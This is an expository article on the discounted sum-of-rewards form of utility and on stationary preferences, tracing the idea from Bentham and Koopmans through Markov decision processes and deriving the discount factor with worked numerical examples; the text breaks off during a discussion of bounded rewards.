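# Stationary Preferences and the Sum-of-Rewards Form of Utility

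## What does it mean to value a sequence of events by adding up rewards?

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, the sum-of-rewards form is a rule for valuing a sequence of events by giving each event a number, called its reward, and adding up the rewards. An event can be anything that happens at one step of the sequence, such as the state the world is in, an outcome the agent receives, or a move from one state to the next. Most versions shrink each reward according to how far in the future it lies, so that a good dinner next week counts for a little less than the same dinner tonight. Economists use the form to model choices between present and future consumption, and computer scientists use it to specify what a machine should try to bring about.

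Adding up rewards is only one way of caring about the future, and a restrictive one, although it is so common that it can look like the definition. This is easier to see if we start without numbers.

### Preferences before numbers

Suppose an agent has to choose between sequences of events, such as several ways the coming year might go. Her preference ordering consists of all her comparisons between pairs of sequences, where she either prefers one or is indifferent. Decision theorists usually require this ordering to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that she can compare any two sequences. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.

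Philosophers have disputed both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as completeness requires. A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A ends up where she began with less money, and nothing stops her from repeating the trades.

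A utility function assigns a number u to every sequence, and it represents the ordering if one sequence gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. For a finite set of sequences, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. To construct one from such an ordering, we can rank the sequences from worst to best, giving ties the same rank, and use each sequence's rank as its number.

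When an agent chooses between sequences that she is certain to get, only the order of their utilities matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe her preferences as well as 1, 2 and 1,000 do. When she chooses between lotteries, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter. A lottery, in this literature, is a probability distribution over sequences, and the standard way to value one is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible sequence's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose one lottery gives even chances of utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of 0 and 5. Their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the agent chooses the first. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four sequences in the same order but raises the second lottery's expected utility to 5, so she chooses the second instead.

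Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved the problem by using the agent's choices between lotteries to fix the distances between the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she likes it exactly as much as Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok must be 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but her preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps.

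Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed which preferences allow this treatment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies their theorem to an agent with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The theorem requires completeness, transitivity and two conditions on lotteries. Under independence, an agent who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function over histories.

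The four conditions constrain only how she deals with probabilities, so her utility function could still score a life by its worst moment, by how it ends, or by how many different things happen in it. The sum-of-rewards form is a proposal about how the utility of a sequence depends on the events in it.

### The formula

Write a sequence as x0, x1, x2 and so on, where x0 happens now. Its utility is then

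u(x0, x1, x2, ...) = r(x0) + γ r(x1) + γ² r(x2) + ...

Here r(x) is the reward for event x. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. All rewards count equally when γ = 1, and only the present event counts when γ = 0.

In a University of Washington lecture on sequential decisions, an agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The utility is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75. If the order is reversed, the utility is 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25. So an agent who discounts prefers to get the large rewards early. At γ = 1, both orders give 6, so she has no preference between them.

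One can also compute the sum from the back. The tail of the sequence 1, 2, 3 (what remains after the first event) would be worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 if it started now. Halving that for the delay and adding the first reward gives 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75 again. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on this shortcut, because an agent that knows the value of a tail can reuse it no matter which events came before.

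Discounting can also keep the total finite when a sequence never ends. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so we can't compare the two sequences by their totals. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds R, the total cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). For example, if the highest reward is 3 and γ = 0.5, the total is at most 6.

In artificial intelligence the formula usually sits inside a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. It also gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the Washington lecture's example, a robot on a grid that tries to go north does so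 80 per cent of the time and slips west or east 10 per cent of the time each. A fixed list of moves would soon go wrong, so the robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Each policy produces a lottery over sequences, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

The best policy can depend on γ. The same lecture has a row of five cells, a to e, with a reward of 10 for leaving by cell a at the western end and a reward of 1 for leaving by cell e at the eastern end. Moves always succeed, and nothing else earns a reward. An agent in cell d is one step from the small reward and three from the large one. Without discounting, it should go west to earn 10 instead of 1. At γ = 0.1, the large reward is worth 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 and the small one 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so it should go east. The two directions are equally good when 10γ³ = γ, or γ ≈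 0.32.

The zero point of the rewards also matters, because adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices when sequences differ in length. Adding 5 to the utility of every sequence changes no choice. Neither does adding a constant to every reward if all sequences have the same length, since every total then rises by the same amount. But an agent can often affect how long a sequence lasts. If a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step it spends in a maze, its best policy is to get out fast. Adding 2 to each reward gives the robot +1 per step, which rewards it for staying in the maze.

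### What the form saves, and what it rules out

Suppose ten different events are possible and a sequence lasts ten steps. There are then ten billion possible sequences, and an unrestricted utility function needs a separate number for each. The sum of rewards needs only eleven numbers, one reward for each event plus γ. This makes it attractive to anyone who has to state a goal for a machine or estimate a person's preferences from a limited record of choices.

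Adding up rewards means that the value of an event cannot depend on the events around it. In the version economists use, for example, whether you want Italian or Thai food tonight has nothing to do with what you ate yesterday, as *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) points out. Suppose a diner who likes variety is planning two evenings. She ranks Italian-then-Thai above Italian twice, and Thai-then-Italian above Thai twice. The two plans that begin with Italian food have the same first reward, so the sum can match her ranking only if r(Thai) is greater than r(Italian). By the same reasoning, the plans that begin with Thai food require r(Italian) to be greater than r(Thai). No choice of rewards and discount factor can therefore reproduce this ordinary preference. A course of antibiotics that works only if the patient finishes it is similarly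 hard to score pill by pill.

The sum-of-rewards form restricts utility functions by requiring the reward r to depend on one event alone. Without that requirement, as Bowling and colleagues observe, one can write any utility function over histories as a sum. The reward for each new event is then the amount by which it raises the utility of everything so far, so Thai food can get a higher reward after Italian than after Thai. But such a reward depends on the entire history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. In a Markov decision process, r corresponds to a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

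### From Bentham's pleasures to Sutton's rewards

The idea of adding up value over time is much older than computing. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, described a procedure for it in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). To judge an act, a person would value each pleasure and pain it produces by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, then "sum up all the values" of the pleasures and of the pains and compare the two totals. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought that the closer people came to it, the more exact their judgments would be.

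Bentham used "fecundity" for the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures, and he insisted that it is not, strictly speaking, part of the pleasure's own value. The later pleasures are counted separately. Rewards in the modern formula work the same way. The reward r for an evening of study doesn't include the value of the career it may lead to, because the career brings its own rewards later.

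Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, restate Bentham's sum in the language of calculus, as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth had done in the nineteenth century. The value of an episode is the integral of the intensity of pleasure over its duration, with pain as a negative intensity. Order therefore makes no difference, as when γ = 1, which seems wrong to people who prefer to eat dessert last. A Benthamite can reply that rearranging the courses changes how intense each pleasure is. That reply is reasonable for someone who adds up feelings, but it does not help a designer who attaches rewards to the dishes, as designers of machines often must, because the reward for dessert is then the same wherever it comes in the meal.

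Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted version to economics in "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937), in which individuals maximise the sum of their discounted future utilities. Economists treat that paper as the foundation of discounted utility theory. In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Fiévet (2022) agrees with them, but adds that Samuelson mainly wanted to find a way to measure utility and dealt with decisions over time only indirectly.

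Markov decision processes go back to Richard Bellman's work of 1957. They became the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be well understood as trying to maximise the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, a single number received at each step. If Sutton is right, even the diner who likes variety can be understood as trying to maximise a sum of rewards, once her situation is described properly.

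*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the hypothesis among three habits of thought that the field should relax. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) calls it central to current theory but cites recent results suggesting that some meaningful goals do not fit it. Expected, cumulative, discounted reward is still the standard approach in work on how rewards relate to preferences, according to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026).

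The long and successful use of the sum-of-rewards formula is some evidence that it is useful, but doesn't explain why an agent who is free to rank whole sequences in any consistent way should rank them by a sum, or what her preferences must be like for a sum to describe them correctly. The University of Washington lecture gives the usual textbook answer, a condition called stationarity. If two futures begin with the same event, that event should not affect which one the agent prefers.

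## What does stationarity say?

Suppose you are choosing between two holidays that begin with the same train journey. One continues with a week of hiking and the other with a week of museums. If your preferences are stationary, you prefer the hiking holiday exactly when you would prefer hiking to museums if either could start today without the journey.

Russell and Norvig (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used, apply this condition to any two sequences with the same first event. An agent with stationary preferences ranks the two sequences as she would rank their tails. To put this in symbols, write a for the shared event, x and y for the tails, and (a, x) for the sequence that begins with a and continues with x. Let x ≻ y mean that the agent prefers x to y. Her preferences are stationary if, for every event a and all tails x and y,

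(a, x) ≻ (a, y) if and only if x ≻ y.

On the right-hand side, x and y start now. The condition holds in both directions, so someone who is indifferent between hiking and museums today cannot prefer one of them after the train journey.

Authors differ over what counts as an event. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, writes the discounted sum over states of the world, though he warns that a naive use of it seldom matches how real people judge present and future rewards. Louppe, in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Liège, states stationarity for sequences of rewards. This assumes that each event already has a numerical reward and that events with the same reward are interchangeable. A derivation of rewards from an agent's preferences must therefore state stationarity for the events themselves. If an event is a move from one state to another,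 both tails must also start in the state where the shared move ended.

### Two requirements in one

Stationarity combines two requirements, one about what happens first and one about delay. We can separate them by asking what each would allow on its own.

What happens first must not affect the ranking of the tails. If you prefer hiking to museums after a train journey, you must also prefer hiking after a flight or a day in bed. In symbols, (a, x) ≻ (a, y) if and only if (b, x) ≻ (b, y), for all a and b.

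Moving both tails one step earlier must not change their ranking either. Someone could violate this even if her ranking of the tails didn't depend on what came first. Suppose she would rather have $100 today than $105 tomorrow, but would rather have $105 in eleven days than $100 in ten, whatever happens in the next ten days. She is more impatient about a one-day delay that starts now than about the same delay later.

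The diner who likes variety has the opposite pattern. Suppose that, if she cooks at home tonight, she ranks tomorrow's restaurants as she would rank them for tonight, with Italian slightly ahead of Thai. The delay alone doesn't change her ranking. But if she eats Italian tonight, she prefers Thai tomorrow, so the first event does change it. Neither she nor the person with the $100 has stationary preferences.

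### Testing two rules

The discounted sum passes the test. As the earlier calculation from the back of a sequence showed, the utility of a sequence is its first reward plus γ times the utility of its tail:

u(a, x) = r(a) + γ u(x).

When we compare two sequences that begin with a, the reward r(a) cancels out:

u(a, x) − u(a, y) = γ [u(x) − u(y)].

If γ is above 0, the two differences have the same sign, so the agent ranks the sequences as she ranks their tails. For example, with γ = 0.5, a tail with rewards 2 and 3 is worth 3.5 and a tail with rewards 1 and 2 is worth 2. With a reward of 10 in front of each, the totals are 11.75 and 11. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75, but the sequence with the better tail is still worth more. The same argument works without discounting, at γ = 1, as long as the totals are finite. It fails at γ = 0, because an agent who cares only about the present event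 is indifferent between any two sequences that start with the same event.

An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, the textbook's chapter on sequential decisions, asks students to test a different rule, which values a sequence by the highest reward anywhere in it. Imagine a climber who cares only about the highest mountain she ever climbs. For her,

u(a, x) = max(r(a), u(x)).

Take one tail whose highest reward is 5 and another whose highest reward is 1. She prefers the tail with the 5. Now let both follow a first event with a reward of 10. The highest reward is 10 in each sequence, so she is indifferent between them. Her preferences are therefore not stationary. The same thing happens whenever the shared event is at least as good as everything in both tails and the tails have different maximums. (The exercise also asks whether rewards on states could still guide her correctly, which they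 can if each state includes a record of her highest mountain so far.)

A shared first event can turn the climber's preference between two tails into a tie, but it never reverses her ranking. Louppe states the condition in only one direction: if (a, x) ≻ (a, y), then x ≻ y. The climber satisfies that version, because if one sequence is still better for her after a shared first mountain, its tail must contain a higher mountain than the other tail does. She violates the converse, that x ≻ y implies (a, x) ≻ (a, y). The definition says "if and only if" because it must include this second implication to exclude her.

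### The economists' versions

Computer scientists borrowed the term from economists. The economist Tjalling Koopmans put it in the title of a Yale discussion paper, *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1959), and published a definition the following year. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* compares his definition with one that Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein gave in 1982.

Koopmans's definition requires that if you prefer one whole stream of outcomes to another, you still prefer it when the same outcome is added to the front of both. This is the right-to-left direction of the textbook condition, and the climber violates it.

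Fishburn and Rubinstein compare single outcomes with dates attached. Under their version of stationarity, if you prefer X in n days to Y in m days, you also prefer X in n + k days to Y in m + k days, for any delay k. The person who prefers $100 today to $105 tomorrow, but prefers $105 on day eleven to $100 on day ten, violates this condition too.

This definition lengthens both delays equally instead of adding a shared first event. To relate it to Koopmans's, we have to specify what happens on the other days. One way, which Fishburn and Rubinstein mention, is to treat "X in three days" as a sequence in which X happens on day three and a null outcome, meaning nothing of interest, happens on all the other days. Adding k days to both delays then puts k null outcomes at the front of both sequences. Koopmans's condition covers this case because it allows any shared events at the front, including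 null ones. So on this reading, anyone who satisfies Koopmans's condition also satisfies Fishburn and Rubinstein's.

The converse is false, and the climber is a counterexample. Suppose staying at home has a reward of 0 and each mountain has a positive reward. If she climbs one mountain and otherwise stays at home, the highest reward in the sequence is the same whether she climbs it next week or next year. Delaying two such climbs equally never changes which one she prefers, so she satisfies Fishburn and Rubinstein's condition even though she violates Koopmans's. A researcher who asks people only about single payments at different dates can therefore find violations of stationarity, but cannot show that someone's preferences over whole sequences are stationary.

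The drawback of filling the other days with null outcomes is that real choices almost never look like that. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who enjoys an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want one every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will have some in nine days. She prefers wine today to no wine today, but she prefers no wine in ten days to wine in ten days, since she will have had a glass the day before. Her preferences violate stationarity on both definitions. She has no settled ranking of "wine in ten days" until we specify what happens on the ninth day. To assume that she does is to assume separability, which means that her ranking of what happens on some dates does not depend on what happens on the others.

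### Before and after the shared event

Every ranking in the definition of stationarity belongs to one preference ordering, which the agent has at one moment. Everyday descriptions of the condition can easily suggest a different property, which compares her preferences at two times. That property requires that if she prefers one of two futures that begin with the same event, she still prefers it after the event has happened.

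Let a be Wednesday's event, and let x and y be two ways things could go from Thursday onwards. An agent is time consistent if she prefers (a, x) to (a, y) on Wednesday exactly when she prefers x to y on Thursday, after a has happened. Her ranking of plans for a given date then does not reverse as the date approaches.

Time invariance means that she ranks futures the same way at every date, when delays are counted from that date. If on Wednesday she prefers $100 that day to $105 on Thursday, then on Thursday she prefers $100 that day to $105 on Friday.

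These two properties imply stationarity. If she prefers (a, x) to (a, y) on Wednesday, time consistency implies that she prefers x to y on Thursday. By time invariance, she would also have preferred x to y on Wednesday if x and y had started then. Each step also works in reverse, so her Wednesday ordering is stationary. *Time consistency and stationarity* presents a version of this argument for dated outcomes and credits a similar result to the economist Halevy (2015). Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third.

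None of them is enough on its own, as we can see by giving three people a choice between a reward of 10 on Thursday and 15 on Friday. Each person multiplies each reward by a weight and picks the one with the larger result.

| Person | Weights on Wednesday for Thursday and Friday | Choice on Wednesday | Weights on Thursday for Thursday and Friday | Choice on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 and 0.4 | Friday (6 against 5) | 1 and 0.5 | Thursday (10 against 7.5) |
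| Ben | 0.5 and 0.4 | Friday (6 against 5) | 0.5 and 0.4 | Friday (6 against 5) |
| Carla | 0.9 and 0.81 | Friday (12.15 against 9) | 1 and 0.5 | Thursday (10 against 7.5) |

Ana's weights depend only on the length of the delay: 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.4 for the day after. Her preferences are therefore time invariant, but she still abandons her plan on Thursday. Her preferences on Wednesday are not stationary. She would take 10 that day over 15 a day later (10 against 7.5), but if both rewards were delayed by another day, she would prefer the 15 (6 against 5).

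Ben has the same weights as Ana on Wednesday, so his Wednesday preferences are not stationary. But he keeps each weight attached to the same calendar day, so he is time consistent (he sticks to his plan) but not time invariant.

Carla discounts with a constant factor of 0.9 on Wednesday and a constant factor of 0.5 on Thursday. Her preferences are stationary on both days, but she drops her plan because she became less patient overnight.

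Under the textbook definition, Carla's preferences are stationary and Ben's are not. The reverse would be true if stationarity meant keeping the same preference after the shared event. The difference matters for the sum-of-rewards form because one list of rewards and one discount factor describe a single ordering. They can describe Carla's preferences on Wednesday, and a second set can describe her preferences on Thursday. Ben reliably carries out his plans, but that does not mean a constant discount factor fits the weights he uses.

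Time invariance is also a stronger condition than it sounds. The wine drinker's tastes never change, and she is time consistent because she agrees with her future self about whether to have wine on day ten. But she wants a glass today, after a day without wine, and doesn't want one on day ten, after a day with wine. This counts as a failure of time invariance because x and y describe only what happens from now on. *Time consistency and stationarity* proposes that we describe her preferences over the past as well as the future. Her preferences are then the same on both days, but this and her time consistency no longer imply that they are stationary.

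The essay also disputes Halevy's statement that he places no separability restrictions on preferences. This objection is reasonable if "X in ten days" leaves the other days unspecified, as it usually does in practice. But it fails if every other day has a null outcome, because each dated outcome then specifies one complete sequence.

### Stationary environments and policies

Computer scientists also use "stationary" for two other things, neither of which concerns what the agent prefers. An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities stay the same over time, which is how Silver (2025) defines a stationary Markov chain in a Princeton lecture. The robot that slips sideways on 20 per cent of its moves is in a stationary environment as long as that rate stays constant. If its wheels wore down and it slipped more often each week, the environment would no longer be stationary, but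 its designer could still value sequences by the same discounted sum.

A policy is stationary if it gives the same action in the same state at every time step. An agent can have stationary preferences in a stationary environment and still need a policy that changes over time. Recall the row of five cells, where an agent in cell d is one step from a reward of 1 and three steps from a reward of 10. Suppose the agent does not discount and the task ends after a fixed number of steps. With three steps left, it should head for the 10. With two steps left, it can no longer reach the 10, so it should take the 1. The agent values rewards the same way throughout, but the best action in cell d depends on the time remaining. Louppe says more generally that a fixed time limit leads to non-stationary policies.

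A fixed reward function and discount factor above 0 make preferences stationary, so an ordinary Markov decision process does not need stationarity as a separate assumption. Other kinds of utility function do not guarantee it. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II* extends the theory beyond additive utility and defines a problem as stationary only if the preferences satisfy a separate stationarity requirement.

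## How does stationarity lead to a sum of rewards?

Discounted sums give stationary preferences, and textbooks also claim the converse. The Kutztown University lecture slides *Rational Decisions* state as a theorem that, for an agent with stationary preferences, "there are only two ways to combine rewards over time", which are to add them as they are or to discount them before adding.

The proof comes from economics and requires more than stationarity. Koopmans derived the discounted sum in 1960, but he had to add an assumption about trade-offs between the first two dates. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected his mathematics and shortened the argument. The steps below follow their proof for infinite sequences that involve no chance.

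### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans began with a utility function u over infinite sequences of consumption and placed five postulates on it. In the notation used so far, they are:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Continuity | For every sequence x and every margin ε, there is a distance δ such that any sequence within δ of one that ranks equal to x has a utility within ε of u(x). The distance between two sequences is the largest gap between them at any date. |
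| 2. Sensitivity | The first event matters at least sometimes: u(a, x) ≠ u(b, x) for some events a and b and some tail x. |
| 3. No complementarity | (a) The ranking of first events does not depend on the tail. (b) The ranking of tails does not depend on the first event. |
| 4. Stationarity | For some event a, u(a, x) ≥ u(a, y) if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). |
| 5. Extreme sequences | There is a best sequence and a worst one. |

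Postulate 4 covers only one shared first event. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2009) points out that, combined with postulate 3(b), it is equivalent to the textbook condition.

Sensitivity excludes some well-known rules, even though it looks trivial. *Recursive Utility* (Becker and Boyd, 2002) gives the example of an agent who values a sequence by its long-run average. No single event changes that average, so the first event never matters to her. Fonseca's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* treats sensitivity as an ethical condition too. Without it, a social planner could starve the first generation to death in return for a permanent improvement, because one generation is negligible next to infinitely many.

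These postulates do not yet produce a sum. They produce a recursive utility function, in which the utility of a sequence depends on one number for its first event and one number for its tail:

u(a, x) = V(s(a), u(x)).

Becker and Boyd have a short proof. Pick any tail x* and let s(a) = u(a, x*) for each first event a. By postulate 3(a), first events with the same s are interchangeable in front of every tail. Stationarity makes tails with the same utility interchangeable after every first event. So the utility of a whole sequence depends only on the s of its first event and the utility of its tail.

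The function V, which economists call the aggregator, combines the two numbers. In the discounted sum, V(s, w) = s + γw. For the climber who cares only about her highest mountain, V is the larger of s and w. Her rule is recursive even though her preferences are not stationary. Stationarity also requires V to always rise when w rises, which excludes her rule but still allows many that are not sums.

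To get from the recursive form to the sum, Koopmans added postulate 3′a. It requires that if two sequences differ only at the first two dates, their ranking does not depend on what they have in common afterwards. Asheim and colleagues consider this the most ethically questionable of his conditions, and stress that without it he would not have got beyond the recursive form.

In 1972 Koopmans published a second version, stated for preferences instead of a utility function. Its axioms were continuity, sensitivity, complete independence between dates, stationarity, monotonicity and the existence of extreme sequences. Sagara (2013) explains in *Representation of Preference Orderings with an Infinite Horizon* that Koopmans cut the sequences off after a finite number of dates, used theorems by Gérard Debreu and William Gorman to obtain a finite sum, and then let the number of dates grow. Bleichrodt,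 Rohde and Wakker use the same method.

### From two dates to a sum

Let each event be an amount of money to spend that day, and let x ≽ y mean that the agent likes x at least as much as y. We assume her preferences are complete and transitive. For now, we consider only sequences that eventually become constant, such as £30 today, £10 tomorrow and £20 every day after that. We also assume her preferences over these sequences are continuous, so a tiny change in the amounts never causes a jump in her ranking.

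The first step applies stationarity repeatedly. If two sequences begin with the same two events, we can remove them one at a time:

(a, b, x) ≽ (a, b, y) if and only if (b, x) ≽ (b, y), if and only if x ≽ y.

Neither a nor b appears in the last comparison. The same is true however many shared events we remove, so the ranking of tails from any date does not depend on what happened before that date.

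The second step introduces the extra premise, which Bleichrodt and colleagues call initial-tradeoff independence. For all events a, b, c and d and all tails x and y,

(a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y).

Suppose you would give up £20 today to have £25 more tomorrow, knowing that you will have £20 a day from the day after tomorrow. This premise requires you to make the same choice if you will instead have £500 a day from then on. Stationarity alone does not require this, because it applies only to pairs of sequences that share their first event, and your two options differ in what you have today.

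Next, we use stationarity to move this premise to later dates. Put any event m in front of both sequences:

(m, a, b, x) ≽ (m, c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x).

The comparison on the right does not involve m, and by the second step it does not depend on x. The agent's trade-offs between the second and third dates therefore do not depend on anything before or after them. Adding more events at the front gives the same result for every pair of neighbouring dates.

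Each pair of neighbouring dates is therefore separable from the rest. We still need to show the same for every other combination of dates, such as today and the day after tomorrow. Gorman proved in 1968 that overlapping separable sets generate further ones. If we number the dates from 0, the sets {0, 1} and {1, 2} overlap at date 1. Sensitivity and stationarity together ensure that every date matters, so by Gorman's theorem the combined set {0, 1, 2} is separable, as are each single date and the pair {0, 2}, which contains the dates the two sets do not share. Repeating this argument shows that every set of dates is separable.

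Debreu's theorem, published in 1960, then supplies the sum. If every set of dates is separable, at least three dates matter, preferences are continuous and the possible events form a range without gaps, there are functions v0, v1, v2 and so on such that the agent ranks sequences by

v0(x0) + v1(x1) + ... + vT−1(xT−1) + wT(e).

Here e is the event that repeats forever from date T, and wT(e) is the value of that constant tail.

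We can get addition out of independence by using it to measure value. Suppose your money tomorrow falls from £25 to £20, and that raising today's money from £10 to £14 would make up for the loss, as would raising it from £14 to £19. These two steps are then worth the same to you, because each makes up for the same loss. We can build a scale for today's money by counting such steps. Independence guarantees that the steps stay equal when we change what happens on other days, or when we measure them against a loss on the third day instead.

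This is also why two dates are not enough. With only two, separability merely requires that the ranking of amounts on one day doesn't depend on the amount on the other. Any rule that always favours more money on both days meets that requirement. Sagara notes that Koopmans gave a counterexample for two dates, and we can easily construct another. Suppose the value of a today and b tomorrow is a + b plus the smaller of the two. Then (0, 2) ties with (1, 0.5), since both are worth 2, and (1, 1) ties with (0.5, 2), since both are worth 3. If some sum v0(a) + v1(b) gave the same ranking, we could add these two equations and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. That would leave

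v0(0) + v1(1) = v0(0.5) + v1(0.5).

But under the rule (0, 1) is worth 1 and (0.5, 0.5) is worth 1.5, so no such sum exists.

### Where the powers of γ come from

So far each date has its own function, and under Debreu's theorem these functions can still differ widely. Ana, for example, also ranks sequences by a sum of date-specific functions, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 on rewards today, tomorrow and the day after. To exclude her weights, we need to use stationarity again.

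The argument relies on the functions in Debreu's sum being almost unique. If two lists of functions rank all sequences in the same way, we can turn one list into the other by multiplying every function by the same positive number and then adding a constant to each. The constants can differ between dates, so all dates share one unit even though each can have its own zero point.

Now put the same event m in front of every sequence. This moves each event one step later, so the sum becomes

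v0(m) + v1(x0) + v2(x1) + v3(x2) + ...

The first term is the same for all sequences, so we can ignore it. By stationarity, the agent ranks the longer sequences as she ranked the original ones. The functions v1, v2, v3, ... therefore give the same ranking as v0, v1, v2, ... when we apply them to the same events. Since the two lists can differ only by a common multiplier and added constants,

vt+1(x) = γ vt(x) + a constant,

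with the same γ at every date. We can remove the constants by choosing one event and giving it a value of 0 at all dates. Then v1 = γv0, v2 = γ²v0, and so on. If we write r for v0, the sum is

r(x0) + γ r(x1) + γ² r(x2) + ...

The weights are powers of one number, γ, because the unit is the same at every date. Ana's second weight is 0.5 times her first, but her third is 0.8 times her second, so her weights are not powers of a single γ.

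### Why γ is below 1

The proof so far shows only that γ is positive. To narrow it down, let w(e) be the value of getting the event e every day from now on. That is the same as getting e today and then e forever from tomorrow, so

w(e) = r(e) + γ w(e).

If γ = 1, then r(e) must be 0 for every event. This contradicts sensitivity, because no event would ever matter.

If γ is above 1, the equation has a solution, w(e) = r(e)/(1 − γ), but the denominator is negative, so the higher the reward for an event, the worse it is to have that event forever. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. For example, let γ = 2, r(cake) = 1 and r(bread) = 0. Three days of cake are worth 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and ten days are worth 1,023, if followed by bread forever. Bread forever is worth 0, and cake forever is worth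 1/(1 − 2) = −1.

We can exclude these preferences by requiring that the very remote future has little effect on the agent's ranking. In Koopmans's work this follows from his assumption of continuity over infinite sequences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker assume it directly, as a condition they call tail robustness. If a sequence is better than having e forever, it must still be better when we replace everything after some distant date with e. The same must hold with "worse" in place of "better". The agent with γ = 2 violates this condition because it ranks cake forever below bread forever, but ranks cake followed by bread above bread forever, no matter how long the cake lasts.

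So γ lies between 0 and 1. Koopmans presented this as a result about impatience, which earlier economists had treated as a separate fact about human nature. His postulates imply a preference for getting good things early without assuming one explicitly. However, the result gives little support to the idea that people ought to be impatient. To derive it, we had to assume that the agent can rank endless sequences and that their remote parts hardly matter to her, and the second assumption already gives less weight to the far future.

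### Working out γ from two choices

Because the theorem makes γ unique, we can find it from an agent's choices. Suppose an event can be no meal (a), a snack (b) or a full meal (c). We can choose the zero and unit of the reward scale, so let r(a) = 0 and r(c) = 1.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between a snack today and a full meal tomorrow, with nothing on the other days, that is, between (b, a, a, ...) and (a, c, a, ...). The first sequence is worth r(b) and the second is worth γ, so r(b) = γ.

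Suppose she is also indifferent between a full meal today and a snack both today and tomorrow, which means between (c, a, a, ...) and (b, b, a, ...). The first is worth 1 and the second is worth r(b) + γ r(b), or γ + γ². Therefore

γ + γ² = 1,

and the positive solution is γ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If she had preferred the full meal instead, γ + γ² would have been less than 1 and γ would have been below 0.618. A preference for the two snacks would have put it above 0.618.

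These values also constrain her other choices. Suppose she will have a full meal every day from the third day on, instead of nothing. This adds γ²/(1 − γ) = 1 to both totals, so she must still be indifferent between two snacks and a full meal followed by no meal. If she now prefers the two snacks, perhaps because she no longer needs to eat as much as possible today, she violates initial-tradeoff independence, and no values of r and γ can describe her preferences.

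### The hidden limit on rewards

Koopmans assumed that the agent ranks every infinite sequence of possible events. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that this assumption forces r to be bounded, so no reward can exceed a certain ceiling, a problem Koopmans did not foresee. The ceiling remains even without postulate 5, which he had considered dropping. For amounts of money, the ceiling rules out r(x) = x and r(x) = √x, both of which economists use.

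Suppose that more money is always better and that r has no upper bound. Then the payments can grow fast enough that the reward at each date t exceeds 1/γᵗ. Each date adds more than 1 to the discounted total, so the total is infinite. The agent must prefer any sequence with an infinite total to any sequence with a finite one.

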